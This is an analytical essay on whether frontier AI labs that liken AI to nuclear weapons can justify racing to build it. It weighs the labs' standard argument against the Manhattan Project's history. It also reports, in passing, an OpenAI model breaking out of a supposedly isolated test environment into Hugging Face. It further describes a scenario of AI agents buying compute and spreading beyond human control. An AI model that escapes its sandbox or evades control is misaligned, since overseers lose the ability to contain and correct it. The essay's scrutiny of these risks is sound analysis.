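# Can an AI lab that compares its technology to nuclear weapons justify racing to build it?

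## The charge of contradiction and the argument it has to answer

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Several of them warn in public that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and some of their leaders have compared it to nuclear weapons. The same companies spend heavily to make their systems more capable, and each tries to match or outpace its rivals. Critics in government, in finance and among AI safety advocates think this work contradicts the warnings. The labs reply that the technology is coming whatever any one of them does, and that the world will be safer if careful developers are in the lead. Physicists gave a similar reason for starting work on the atomic bomb, so that project is the natural comparison.

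The dispute flared in June 2026 over *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, two senior figures at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's codebase. The trend, they warned, pointed towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors, and people might then lose control of them. They wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, replied in an X post quoted by Outlook Business that Anthropic compares AI to "nukes", warns that it could end humanity, and then races ahead anyway: "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you."

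The post summarizes that one essay loosely. Favaro and Clark mentioned nuclear weapons only to discuss arms control, noting that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and they wrote about losing control, not about the end of humanity. But Anthropic's leaders have made the direct comparison elsewhere, so these inaccuracies do not refute the charge of contradiction.

Keith Rabois, a venture capital investor, said in 2025 that a lab that believed its own warnings could shut itself down and lobby instead. He meant this as a taunt, but *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same demand in earnest, out of concern about the danger. Pressure now also comes from inside the labs, where Fortune (2026) reported in September that employees were breaking ranks and asking former colleagues whether they wanted to keep doing the work.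 In the same report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules on every company.

### The argument in steps

The labs had their reply ready long before Sacks posted. When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, they wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI's 2018 charter went further and answered Rabois's point seven years before he made it. It said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of capability to have any influence on how the technology turned out, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.

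Anthropic has made the case at greater length, first in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and most compactly in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave. In the constitution, the company concedes that it holds a "peculiar position" because it is developing what it regards as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet". The standard argument, put together from these texts, runs as follows.

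1. AI of very great power may arrive soon, and it could do catastrophic harm.
2. Someone will build it whether or not this lab takes part.
3. How things turn out depends on who is at the front when it arrives.
4. The research that would make it safe needs models at the frontier.
5. This lab will take more care than whoever would otherwise hold its place.
6. By taking part, the lab does not speed up the race so much that it cancels the good it does.
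7. Therefore this lab should build frontier models, and stay at or near the front.

Anthropic does not list the point about speed as a premise, but its conclusion depends on it, because a lab that made the race much faster could be the most careful competitor and still leave everyone worse off. *Core views* treats the point as a worry. It says the company must "make every effort" to keep safety-motivated research from hastening dangerous technology, but must not become so cautious that careful researchers only ever work on outdated systems. Anthropic took the worry seriously enough to say in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but put safety research before public release.

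These steps call for different kinds of evidence. The need for frontier models comes closest to a factual claim that outsiders could check. Anthropic argued that some safety methods work only on large models, which is a claim about existing techniques. It also argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, which is a guess about the future. Even if both claims are true, they show only that safety researchers need access to frontier models, not that a safety-minded company has to build them. The Forum essay argues that much research does not require the newest models, and that a lab that had stopped training its own could make deals with other companies to study theirs. Anthropic's texts contain a partial answer, which is that an organisation also has to learn how to build safety research into real systems quickly, and that is hard to do from outside.

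Most of the rest is forecast. Anthropic's 2023 forecast that rapid progress would continue has held up well. By its 2026 figures, the software tasks its models could complete grew from ones that take a person about four minutes in March 2024 to ones that take twelve hours two years later. The danger is still a forecast, but it rests on the fact that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. Anthropic admits this against its own interest. Alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, was still among the things Favaro and Clark were least certain about in 2026.

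The claim that someone else would build it is harder to test than an ordinary forecast, because it is about what would happen if this lab did not take part. The passage of time won't settle it, since nobody can observe the world without the lab. The growth curves in *Core views* don't test it either, because they describe an industry that already included Anthropic's founders. By the company's own account, they led the effort to train GPT-3, an early large language model, before they left OpenAI. The constitution states the premise only as a condition, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", and a reader who rejects that condition has no reason to accept the bet.

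The remaining claim, that the lab is more careful than the alternative, is the lab's judgement of itself and deserves the most scepticism. The people making it have careers and fortunes tied to the answer, and it has to hold in later years, under pressures the company has not yet met. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its work on AI development might bias its view of how fast AI would advance, and that concern applies more strongly here. Critics sometimes overstate the claim. Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, wrote in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* that the constitution would entrust the frontier to Anthropic's laboratories alone. The actual wording favours "safety-focused labs", in the plural, over developers who care less about safety. This more modest claim is easier to defend, but it weakens the case for any one lab if another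 careful lab would take its place.

The argument is stronger in some possible futures than in others. In *Core views*, Anthropic sorts these futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If it is easy, what the company does matters much less. If it is essentially impossible, then "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and the company's job is to gather the evidence and warn others. The case for building at the frontier is strongest in between, where catastrophe is plausible and a large scientific effort could prevent it.

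Anthropic added that it should always act as if it may be in the worst case until it has sufficient evidence that it is not. Its position comes closest to contradicting itself here, because it is building towards "very advanced" AI while assuming it may be in a world where nobody should build it. The words "very advanced" leave room for a lab to train today's models to find out which world it is in, but the position is consistent only if there is a level of capability the lab will not pass without that evidence.

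### Three meanings of "coherent"

Critics who call the labs' position incoherent often mean something different by the word than the position's defenders do. The word has at least three meanings in this debate.

- **Consistent beliefs.** The things the lab believes can all be true together.
- **Fitting means.** Given those beliefs, what the lab does is the best available way to reach its stated aim.
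- **Matching conduct.** The other things the lab does are what one would expect if the reason it gives were its real reason.

Suppose a fisherman tells his neighbours that the cod are close to collapse. He keeps fishing because, he says, the other boats would take his share anyway, and he uses a wide net that lets the young fish escape. His position is consistent. Then a neighbour finds that his boat carries the same fine net everyone else uses, and at the next harbour meeting he opposes a catch limit that would bind every boat equally. His beliefs are still consistent, and he may well be right about the cod, but the reason he gave no longer explains what he does. His fishing could also do more harm than good even if he kept his word. If he fits a new sonar to stay competitive and the whole fleet copies it, his wide net will not make up for the extra catch.

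"This could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons" and "we are building it" can both be true, so Sacks's post fails as a charge of inconsistent beliefs, which is what it sounds like. A lab can also think that it would be best if nobody built the technology and second best to be among those who do. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested that Anthropic take roughly this line with government. He wanted the company to present itself as well placed to handle the safety problem, while adding that it would be better if no lab were moving towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people.

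Rabois holds that a company frightened of AI would serve its aim better by closing and lobbying than by building it. To answer him, the lab has to show that its presence lowers the danger by more than its departure would, not just that its position is consistent. Liron Shapira, Miles's opponent in the debate, gave one reason to doubt that it does. He said that when a company known for its concern about safety builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". If he is right, the lab's good reputation contributes to the harm, an effect that the standard argument leaves out.

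The complaints about money concern Anthropic's conduct. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a week before *When AI builds itself* appeared. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, accused the company of promoting a pause it did not plan to take, and called the essay "cost-free" rhetoric. Others have long spoken of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) defines as hyping products as so good that they are bad. Albergotti judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it", and Shapira agreed that its employees' concern is genuine. Their sincerity counts against the marketing theory, but it does much less to answer Marcus, because sincere people can run a company whose conduct does not fit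 its reasons. Profiting from a warning also does not make the warning false.

A further accusation is moral and does not depend on whether a lab's position is coherent. A reader replying to *When AI builds itself* on the forum LessWrong wrote that a company racing to recursive self-improvement without having solved alignment cannot excuse itself by pointing to bad actors, because it has become one. This reader treated it as certain that such a race kills everyone, which no lab accepts, but the objection still applies if the race only has some probability of doing so. A lab's position may be consistent and still rest on false premises, and even if the premises are true, it may be wrong to act on them.

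### The bomb and the labs

The atomic bomb is a useful comparison because its makers also feared a rival and the historical record extends well beyond their decision to build it.

- **August 1939:** Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.
- **1942:** The US Army takes charge of the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project.
- **July 1945:** The project tests the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert.
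- **August 1945:** The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **August 1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **November 1952:** The United States tests the first hydrogen bomb, several hundred times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The best-known frontier labs are American companies. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and by June 2026 it had passed OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion. Google's subsidiary Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and Nolan also counts Meta and Elon Musk's xAI among the competitors that any joint pause would have to include. The argument also concerns Chinese rivals. One government ran the Manhattan Project, in secret and in wartime, and could have ordered it to stop. The labs are private companies that sell to the public and raise money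 from investors on the strength of their progress, and none can order another to stop.

Anyone judging the labs' answer can take the following questions in order, because the later ones may not matter if the answer fails an early one.

1. What does the lab believe, and in what sense does it compare AI to nuclear weapons?
2. Would someone else build the technology anyway, and how soon?
3. Does the lab's joining the race lower the total risk or raise it?
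4. Would being first decide the outcome, and for whom?
5. Under what condition would the lab stop, and would that condition hold under pressure?
6. Does the rest of its conduct fit the reason it gives?
7. If every answer so far favours the lab, what could still make it wrong to go ahead?

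## Write down what the lab believes, and which kind of nuclear threat it means

Judging whether a lab's conduct fits its beliefs requires a written record of those beliefs, in terms the speaker would accept. The record should include who stated the belief and on whose behalf, what event they had in mind, how likely they thought it was, by when, and on what condition. If they compared the technology to nuclear weapons, the record should also include which danger they meant, because people use the comparison for three different dangers and only one gives a lab a reason to hurry.

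A September 2026 post on X by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a good example to practice on. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the race between the labs. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reprints the post. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put his personal estimate above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve it.

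| Entry | Hubinger's post |
|---|---|
| Who is speaking | The head of alignment science at Anthropic |
| On whose behalf | "We" for the belief that AI could kill everyone; himself alone for the number |
| What event | The death of all humans, not a lesser catastrophe |
| How likely | More than 10%, with no upper limit |
| By when | Within ten years, so by about 2036 |
| On what condition | None stated |

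Press coverage altered two of these entries within a day. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to 10%, and the summary added "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's post. With that condition, the figure describes a world in which nobody takes precautions, and a lab could reply that it takes plenty. But Hubinger credited his employer with real effort in the same post where he gave the figure.

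A more common error is to treat one employee's estimate, such as Hubinger's, as Anthropic's position. In its August 2026 safety report, as Maxwell describes it, Anthropic found a low risk that highly capable AI would carry out research on its own with catastrophic results, though it was less confident of this than before. That finding is compatible with Hubinger's estimate, which concerns the more capable systems of the next ten years. He too thinks that current models pose little risk.

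His remark about the missing plan deserves more weight than his percentage, which is a guess about the future, because the remark describes the current state of work he leads. It is still one person's assessment, but few people are better placed to make it.

### What the percentages can show

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, has said around 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, recently said 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

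The guesses don't all concern the same event. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Comparing Amodei's range with Hubinger's estimate therefore doesn't show which of them is more worried, because a catastrophe that most people survived might count for Amodei but would not for Hubinger. A survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland was more careful to specify a period and conditions. It asked experts about 2025 to 2030, assuming business as usual, and they put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%.

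People who give even a rough estimate of the risk are committed to what it implies. If Hubinger's 10% is ten times too high, the remaining 1% chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about the toll of the Second World War. Profit or scientific curiosity would be a poor excuse for a risk of that size, so the standard argument has to rest on reducing the danger.

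The percentages that lab leaders give for the risk of catastrophe don't show whether their own lab raises or lowers it, because they describe a world that includes every lab. A chief executive who says 20% might think the risk would be 30% without his company, or 10%. Only the difference between the risk with the company and the risk without it bears on whether the company should exist, and leaders seldom state it.

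In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei also argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He had already called the odds good "if we act decisively and carefully" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). There he denied that misaligned AI was inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but thought it a real risk.

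Without the condition, a critic can misquote the 25% as a risk Amodei has accepted whatever happens, and an admirer can misquote the good odds as a plain forecast. In the January essay, Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls on chips and limited regulation. By his own account, then, governments were not yet acting decisively, as the condition requires, and a director or reporter could fairly ask him what he thinks the odds are if they never do.

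### Weapon, material or accident

The physicists who wanted Roosevelt to act in 1939 feared a strategic weapon, one that gives its holder power over everyone who lacks it. If Germany alone had the bomb, it could dictate terms to the rest of the world. The obvious remedy for that danger is to get the weapon first, or at least no later than the rival does. This is the sense of the comparison that supports racing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, used it about China in September 2026 when he said, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

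Bessent was speaking for a country. A company that uses his reasoning has to explain why the country needs that particular company to lead. Fear of China may be a reason for some American lab to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but it gives Anthropic little reason to stay ahead of OpenAI.

Plutonium is dangerous in another way. A government that makes it has to worry about theft, smuggling and careless buyers, even if no rival state is close to making its own. For AI, Amodei's main example is biological weapons. He argues that the skill to make one and the desire to kill at random now seldom occur in the same person. An AI system that could coach a novice through months of laboratory work would remove that protection.

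If the danger is that a material can spread, that is a reason for secrecy, guards, and licences for the few who may handle it, but not for speed, because the first lab to make the material also creates the first supply that can be stolen. A lab may argue that it would be a better guardian than its rivals, but that is a reason to license and inspect it, and it would apply just as well if the lab arrived second.

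Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may make AI look easier to control than it is. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years ago that nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and protected information, while newer technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

The Manhattan Project also had to consider an accident that would harm everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations indicated that it would not, but if they had been wrong, it would not have mattered whose bomb it was. Losing control of a very capable AI system would be the same kind of accident. Winning the race would then bring no advantage, because the winner would suffer along with everyone else. Rivals would therefore share an interest in slowing down, provided that they all believed in the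 danger.

Even then, part of the standard argument holds, because it can still matter who builds the system if one developer is less likely to cause the accident. But the lab's whole case now depends on its being more careful than its rivals, and any haste weakens that case.

Amodei treats "autonomy risks", in which AI systems act against people, separately from misuse for destruction and misuse for seizing power. For destruction, he worries most about individuals and small groups, who need little strength if attacking is much easier than defending. For seizing power, he worries most about the largest actors, starting with the Chinese Communist Party and including AI companies. He also admits that taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

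A lab can sincerely believe in all three dangers, but it has to say which one takes priority when they conflict. In January, Amodei proposed denying chips to authoritarian states, which might slow them by a few years, and letting democracies use that time to build more carefully. This is the best available way to reconcile the fear of a rival's weapon with the fear of an accident. It works only if someone actually uses the time to build more carefully, and a company under commercial pressure may prefer to keep its lead.

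### Amodei's nuclear comparisons

When Sacks accused Anthropic of comparing AI to "nukes", he combined several remarks on different subjects. The most detailed are in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Amodei thinks the best analogy for regulating AI, "at least at the current stage", is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which modern economies need and which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

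After a plane crash, investigators can study what went wrong and the manufacturer can correct the design. Amodei thinks AI may stop being like aircraft in this way, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. Governments might then need tougher measures than the ones he proposes. He gives no probability that this will happen.

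Amodei's wording suggests a dangerous material that can spread, as does his footnoted example of severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A "threat to humanity" could also cover loss of control, and he does not separate the two here. He also gives no threshold for deciding when AI has stopped resembling aircraft. A legislator who accepts the analogy should ask for one, since otherwise the company building the systems would be among the first to judge whether that had happened.

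Later in the same essay he turns to geopolitics, and there he compares AI to nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon. He writes that all future strategy must form around AI, which is "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He states this belief very strongly, but his argument for it depends on AI soon becoming something close to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of copies of a system more able than any human expert. In support, he claims that a country three years behind could be hopelessly outmatched. He therefore proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries.

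In a single essay, Amodei compares AI to airplanes and ranks it above nuclear weapons. The statements are consistent, because the airplane comparison is about the safety of today's products and the nuclear one is about the power that later systems could give a state. But they support conflicting policies, since safety tests may delay a release and every delay is a disadvantage in strategic competition.

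His January remark about North Korea was narrower than either, because it was about selling chips, not about Anthropic's own models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He made the same comparison at Davos that month, though *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm* (Harvey, 2026) reports that he used the milder wording "a bit like".

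The comparison is loose even on those terms. Chips are an ingredient, so they are more like enrichment equipment than finished warheads. Amodei also describes export controls as a way to hold back for a few years a country he already ranks second in the world in AI, whereas a ban on arming North Korea is meant to keep a state from getting the weapons at all.

By September he was putting more weight on the danger of going too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and he listed loss of control first among the risks. He still wanted to build AI, arguing that not doing so would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but he thought building it too fast was reckless. Anyone recording Anthropic's position should date each entry, because the June essay no longer gives all of it.

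### The other labs

OpenAI's leaders have been less exact. Scribner quotes Sam Altman, its chief executive, as saying that models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". This warning has no probability, date or condition, and it comes closest to the fear of an accident. In 2023, however, Altman and two colleagues proposed handling superintelligence like a dangerous material, with an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

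Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described the accident more concretely. In a personal essay quoted by Axios, he imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. "A genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act," he wrote. The entry for Ball should record that the essay was personal and that his warning was conditional. The file should also include Jakub Pachocki's September essay, recorded as the view of OpenAI's chief scientist. In it, he doubted that any lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

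Google DeepMind's clearest nuclear comparison is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed along with Altman and Amodei. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories compared the severity of these dangers but did not say how AI might cause extinction, so their signatures alone don't show which kind of nuclear threat any of them had in mind.

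Harvey reports that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei were both willing to slow down somewhat if Chinese firms would agree to do the same. Hassabis estimated that those firms were about six months behind. His position resembles that of someone who fears both an accident and a rival's victory, and so sees value in slowing down only if the rival does too.

Musk has given more numbers than the others, and they are hard to reconcile. In July 2026, IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) reported that he accepted a 20% chance of annihilation and expected humans to lose control of AI within a decade. Two months later, he told China Media Group that a good outcome was about 90% likely and a bad one 10%, according to the Russian news site Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). He may have become more hopeful or been answering a different question,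 since "bad" and "annihilation" may not mean the same thing.

Musk's view of control creates a larger problem for any argument that xAI must win. If people will not be in charge in ten years, whoever builds the systems, winning gives the winner no lasting power. In August Musk gave a reason why his company needed to build powerful AI before others, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of it. A month later Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Their responses are weak evidence of what either man believes and don't commit either company to anything.

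The charge of contradiction does not apply to people who deny that AI is dangerous, because building a powerful but safe technology quickly needs no special justification. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the worries "made up" in September 2026, according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). He does not doubt that AI is powerful, and Axios names him among those who spoke that month of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

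Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is close to this position. He thinks that an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which compares how likely the two dangers are but not how bad they would be. Neither Huang nor LeCun is building something that he says could kill everyone. They may still be wrong about the facts, and Huang's judgement deserves as much scepticism as the labs' because his company sells them chips.

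### Where the comparison breaks down

Rebecca Gibbons, writing for the national security site War on the Rocks, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she observes that the comparison has become more prominent than at least fifty others and is now common in government rhetoric. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and the US energy secretary has called the current competition "Manhattan Project 2".

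Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful, which is how few people make the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can decide to release a model that may eventually contribute to harming millions. That similarity holds whether or not AI ever becomes as destructive as a bomb. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision.

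A missile kills within half an hour of the order, whereas Gibbons says the harm from AI comes later, when people use a released model maliciously on a large scale. She quotes two other experts who argue that the nuclear world has nothing comparable to the public release of a technology that anyone can use and improve. This is a serious problem for a lab that compares its models to strategic weapons while selling the public access to them. If a lab believes that its models are becoming weapons or dangerous materials, it should be able to say at what point it would stop offering them to the public.

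Her contrast works less well for loss of control, which can happen without a public release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in a supposedly isolated environment. A lab could keep its most capable systems as secret as the Manhattan Project kept the bomb and still have an accident on its own premises.

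The Manhattan Project label also encourages people to read the nuclear comparison as being about a strategic weapon before anyone has argued for that reading. It calls to mind an enemy, a single national effort and a finish line. A politician who starts with that reading will tend to take a warning about loss of control as a reason to hurry.

Labs can encourage the same confusion when they cite loss of control to show how seriously they take the danger, then cite China to explain why they cannot slow down. Both fears may be justified, but a lead over China doesn't help if the lab loses control of the system that provides it. Critics also confuse the two senses when they quote Amodei's line about North Korea as a confession that he is building a bomb. He was arguing about who should be allowed to buy chips.

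## Test whether someone else would build it anyway

The rest of the standard argument depends on the claim that powerful AI is coming whether or not this lab takes part. Anyone who makes that claim should give some evidence that somebody else is trying to build the same thing and has the money and skill to finish it. The evidence should also cover how soon they would finish, and how much of their speed comes from following the lab that cites them as its reason for hurrying.

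Suppose a lab would reach some level of capability in January and its nearest rival would reach it in April. If the rival works independently, the lab would delay the technology by three months by quitting the race. If the rival would only make April because copying the lab's methods saved it six months, the delay would be nine months. But if the rival hired the lab's researchers and took over its customers, it might finish before April. The gap between the two labs is therefore only a first estimate of the delay and needs adjusting for copying and hiring.

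### The fear of a German bomb

In 1939 physicists had good reason to fear a German bomb. Chemists in Berlin had first split uranium the year before, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist, had stayed in Germany. That August, Einstein signed a letter that Leo Szilard had helped to draft, warning Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many people thought Germany might be two years ahead and, unless they learned otherwise, assumed that its best scientists were working on a bomb, backed by the full capacity of German industry.

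In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, gave the fear of a German bomb a firmer basis. In a few days they worked out that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of the metal, could set off an enormous explosion. They had no information that anyone in Germany had had the same idea, but the data they used were published, so they thought Germany might well be developing the weapon. The best answer they could see was to threaten to retaliate with the same weapon. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) point out in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the two men had learned physics from many of the same teachers as their German counterparts.

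None of them had evidence of a German bomb project. They knew that Germany had the scientists, the uranium and the motive, and in wartime that was enough to act on. If they had wrongly assumed that Germany was doing nothing, Hitler might have ended up with the only atomic bombs.

Germany's uranium project was meant to study nuclear energy, and Heisenberg's task was to devise a reactor. In December 1941, as the war in Russia turned against Germany, the authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army then handed the project back to the Reich Research Council. By June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had concluded that trying to build a bomb was futile, and he started the V-2 rocket programme instead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) attributes the June decision to Hitler, and reports that Speer and the physicists expected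 a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war.

Popp and his co-authors conclude that the German bomb programme "was never started". Nobody in Germany produced an equivalent of Frisch and Peierls's calculation. The electricity for one uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about as much as Germany's entire wartime nuclear programme. The historian Mark Walker, whom they criticise, thinks the German scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. But he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, so on either account there was no German bomb to race against.

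The fear of a German bomb was closest to the truth in 1940. Popp and colleagues estimate that a uranium bomb was always beyond Germany's means, but that a determined programme begun by about the middle of that year might have produced a few plutonium bombs by 1944. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley reported that uranium exposed to neutrons eventually turns into a new, long-lived element, later named plutonium. Their paper was the last article on fission to appear in an American journal during the war. German physicists read it and realised that the element could serve as an explosive, but the German army did nothing with the idea for at least a year and a half, and Germany never built the bomb.

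### How the Allies checked

For most of the war, the Allies knew very little about the German project. Preston (2017) describes officers piecing together fragments from many sources, under pressure because they could not rule out the worst case. American secrecy made this harder, because military intelligence officers could not be told about atomic energy and so could not judge what they found.

Some of the best evidence about whether Germany was racing to build a bomb was in its published journals. They carried about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls read the journals for the first few years and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the American bomb, examined a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he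 warned that it might be a deception. Popp and his co-authors accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such papers as proof.

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) makes the stronger claim that the British might have prevented the atomic age by sharing what they knew. It says they knew by the summer of 1942 that heavy water, a material for reactors, was going from Norway to only two addresses in Germany. That was good evidence that the German programme was still small and experimental, but not that Germany would keep it that way.

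In the autumn of 1943 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed a mission to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. The army called it Alsos, and its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist. According to the New York Review of Books, he knew many of the German scientists personally but had no first-hand knowledge of the American project, so he could question prisoners without revealing much about it. In Italy, two physicists told the mission that a German bomb would take at least a decade. In Paris, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie said the Germans had made little progress.

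The decisive evidence came from Strasbourg, where the Nazis had appointed leading German scientists to the university. Alsos reached the city in November 1944. The captured scientists refused to talk, but according to HistoryNet, Goudsmit found and read a large collection of their papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg. The museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says he concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time".

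The project continued even though the premise that had justified it was now known to be false. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more certainty about Germany. He did not write that the danger seemed definitely over until his men had found some 1,100 tons of uranium ore in April 1945. By then the project's aim had changed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for a first strike on Japan.

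People can therefore adopt a reasonable premise and later find that it is false. The Allies' mistake was starting a serious check so late and letting the project grow until the answer hardly mattered. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, while Alsos had 114 at the end of the war in Europe. The mistake mattered because, as the Bulletin argues, the American sprint did nothing to deter Hitler and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner.

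Experts can also underestimate a rival. Houghton, in a study of American atomic intelligence, writes that the consensus in Washington put the earliest likely Soviet bomb in 1953. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested one in 1949. A lab can fairly cite this as a reason not to dismiss its rivals, but the remedy for both overestimating and underestimating them is to keep checking their progress.

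### OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals

The labs have a great advantage over the physicists of 1939 because they can see their rivals. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the best-known company working towards human-level AI, in 2014. Altman, Musk and their co-founders announced OpenAI in December 2015. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

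OpenAI's founders were right that Google was working on AI and could afford to continue. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Google was slow to turn its language models into products for the public, and OpenAI made it hurry by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. A few months later Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

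Anthropic's founders had better evidence than OpenAI's founders did that someone else would build the technology anyway. They had worked at OpenAI and knew first-hand that it meant to build larger models, though partly because they had led that work themselves. Their decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 was also a small test of that claim. OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year after Anthropic trained its model, so holding Claude back did not keep chatbots from the public for long.

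But Anthropic added another well-funded competitor at the frontier rather than replacing one, and Musk added one more when he founded xAI in 2023. People who had helped to build OpenAI started both labs. Curi, Mills and Fried report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over its race with OpenAI, said the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The race already existed when Anthropic's founders joined it, but their company is now one of its two main competitors.

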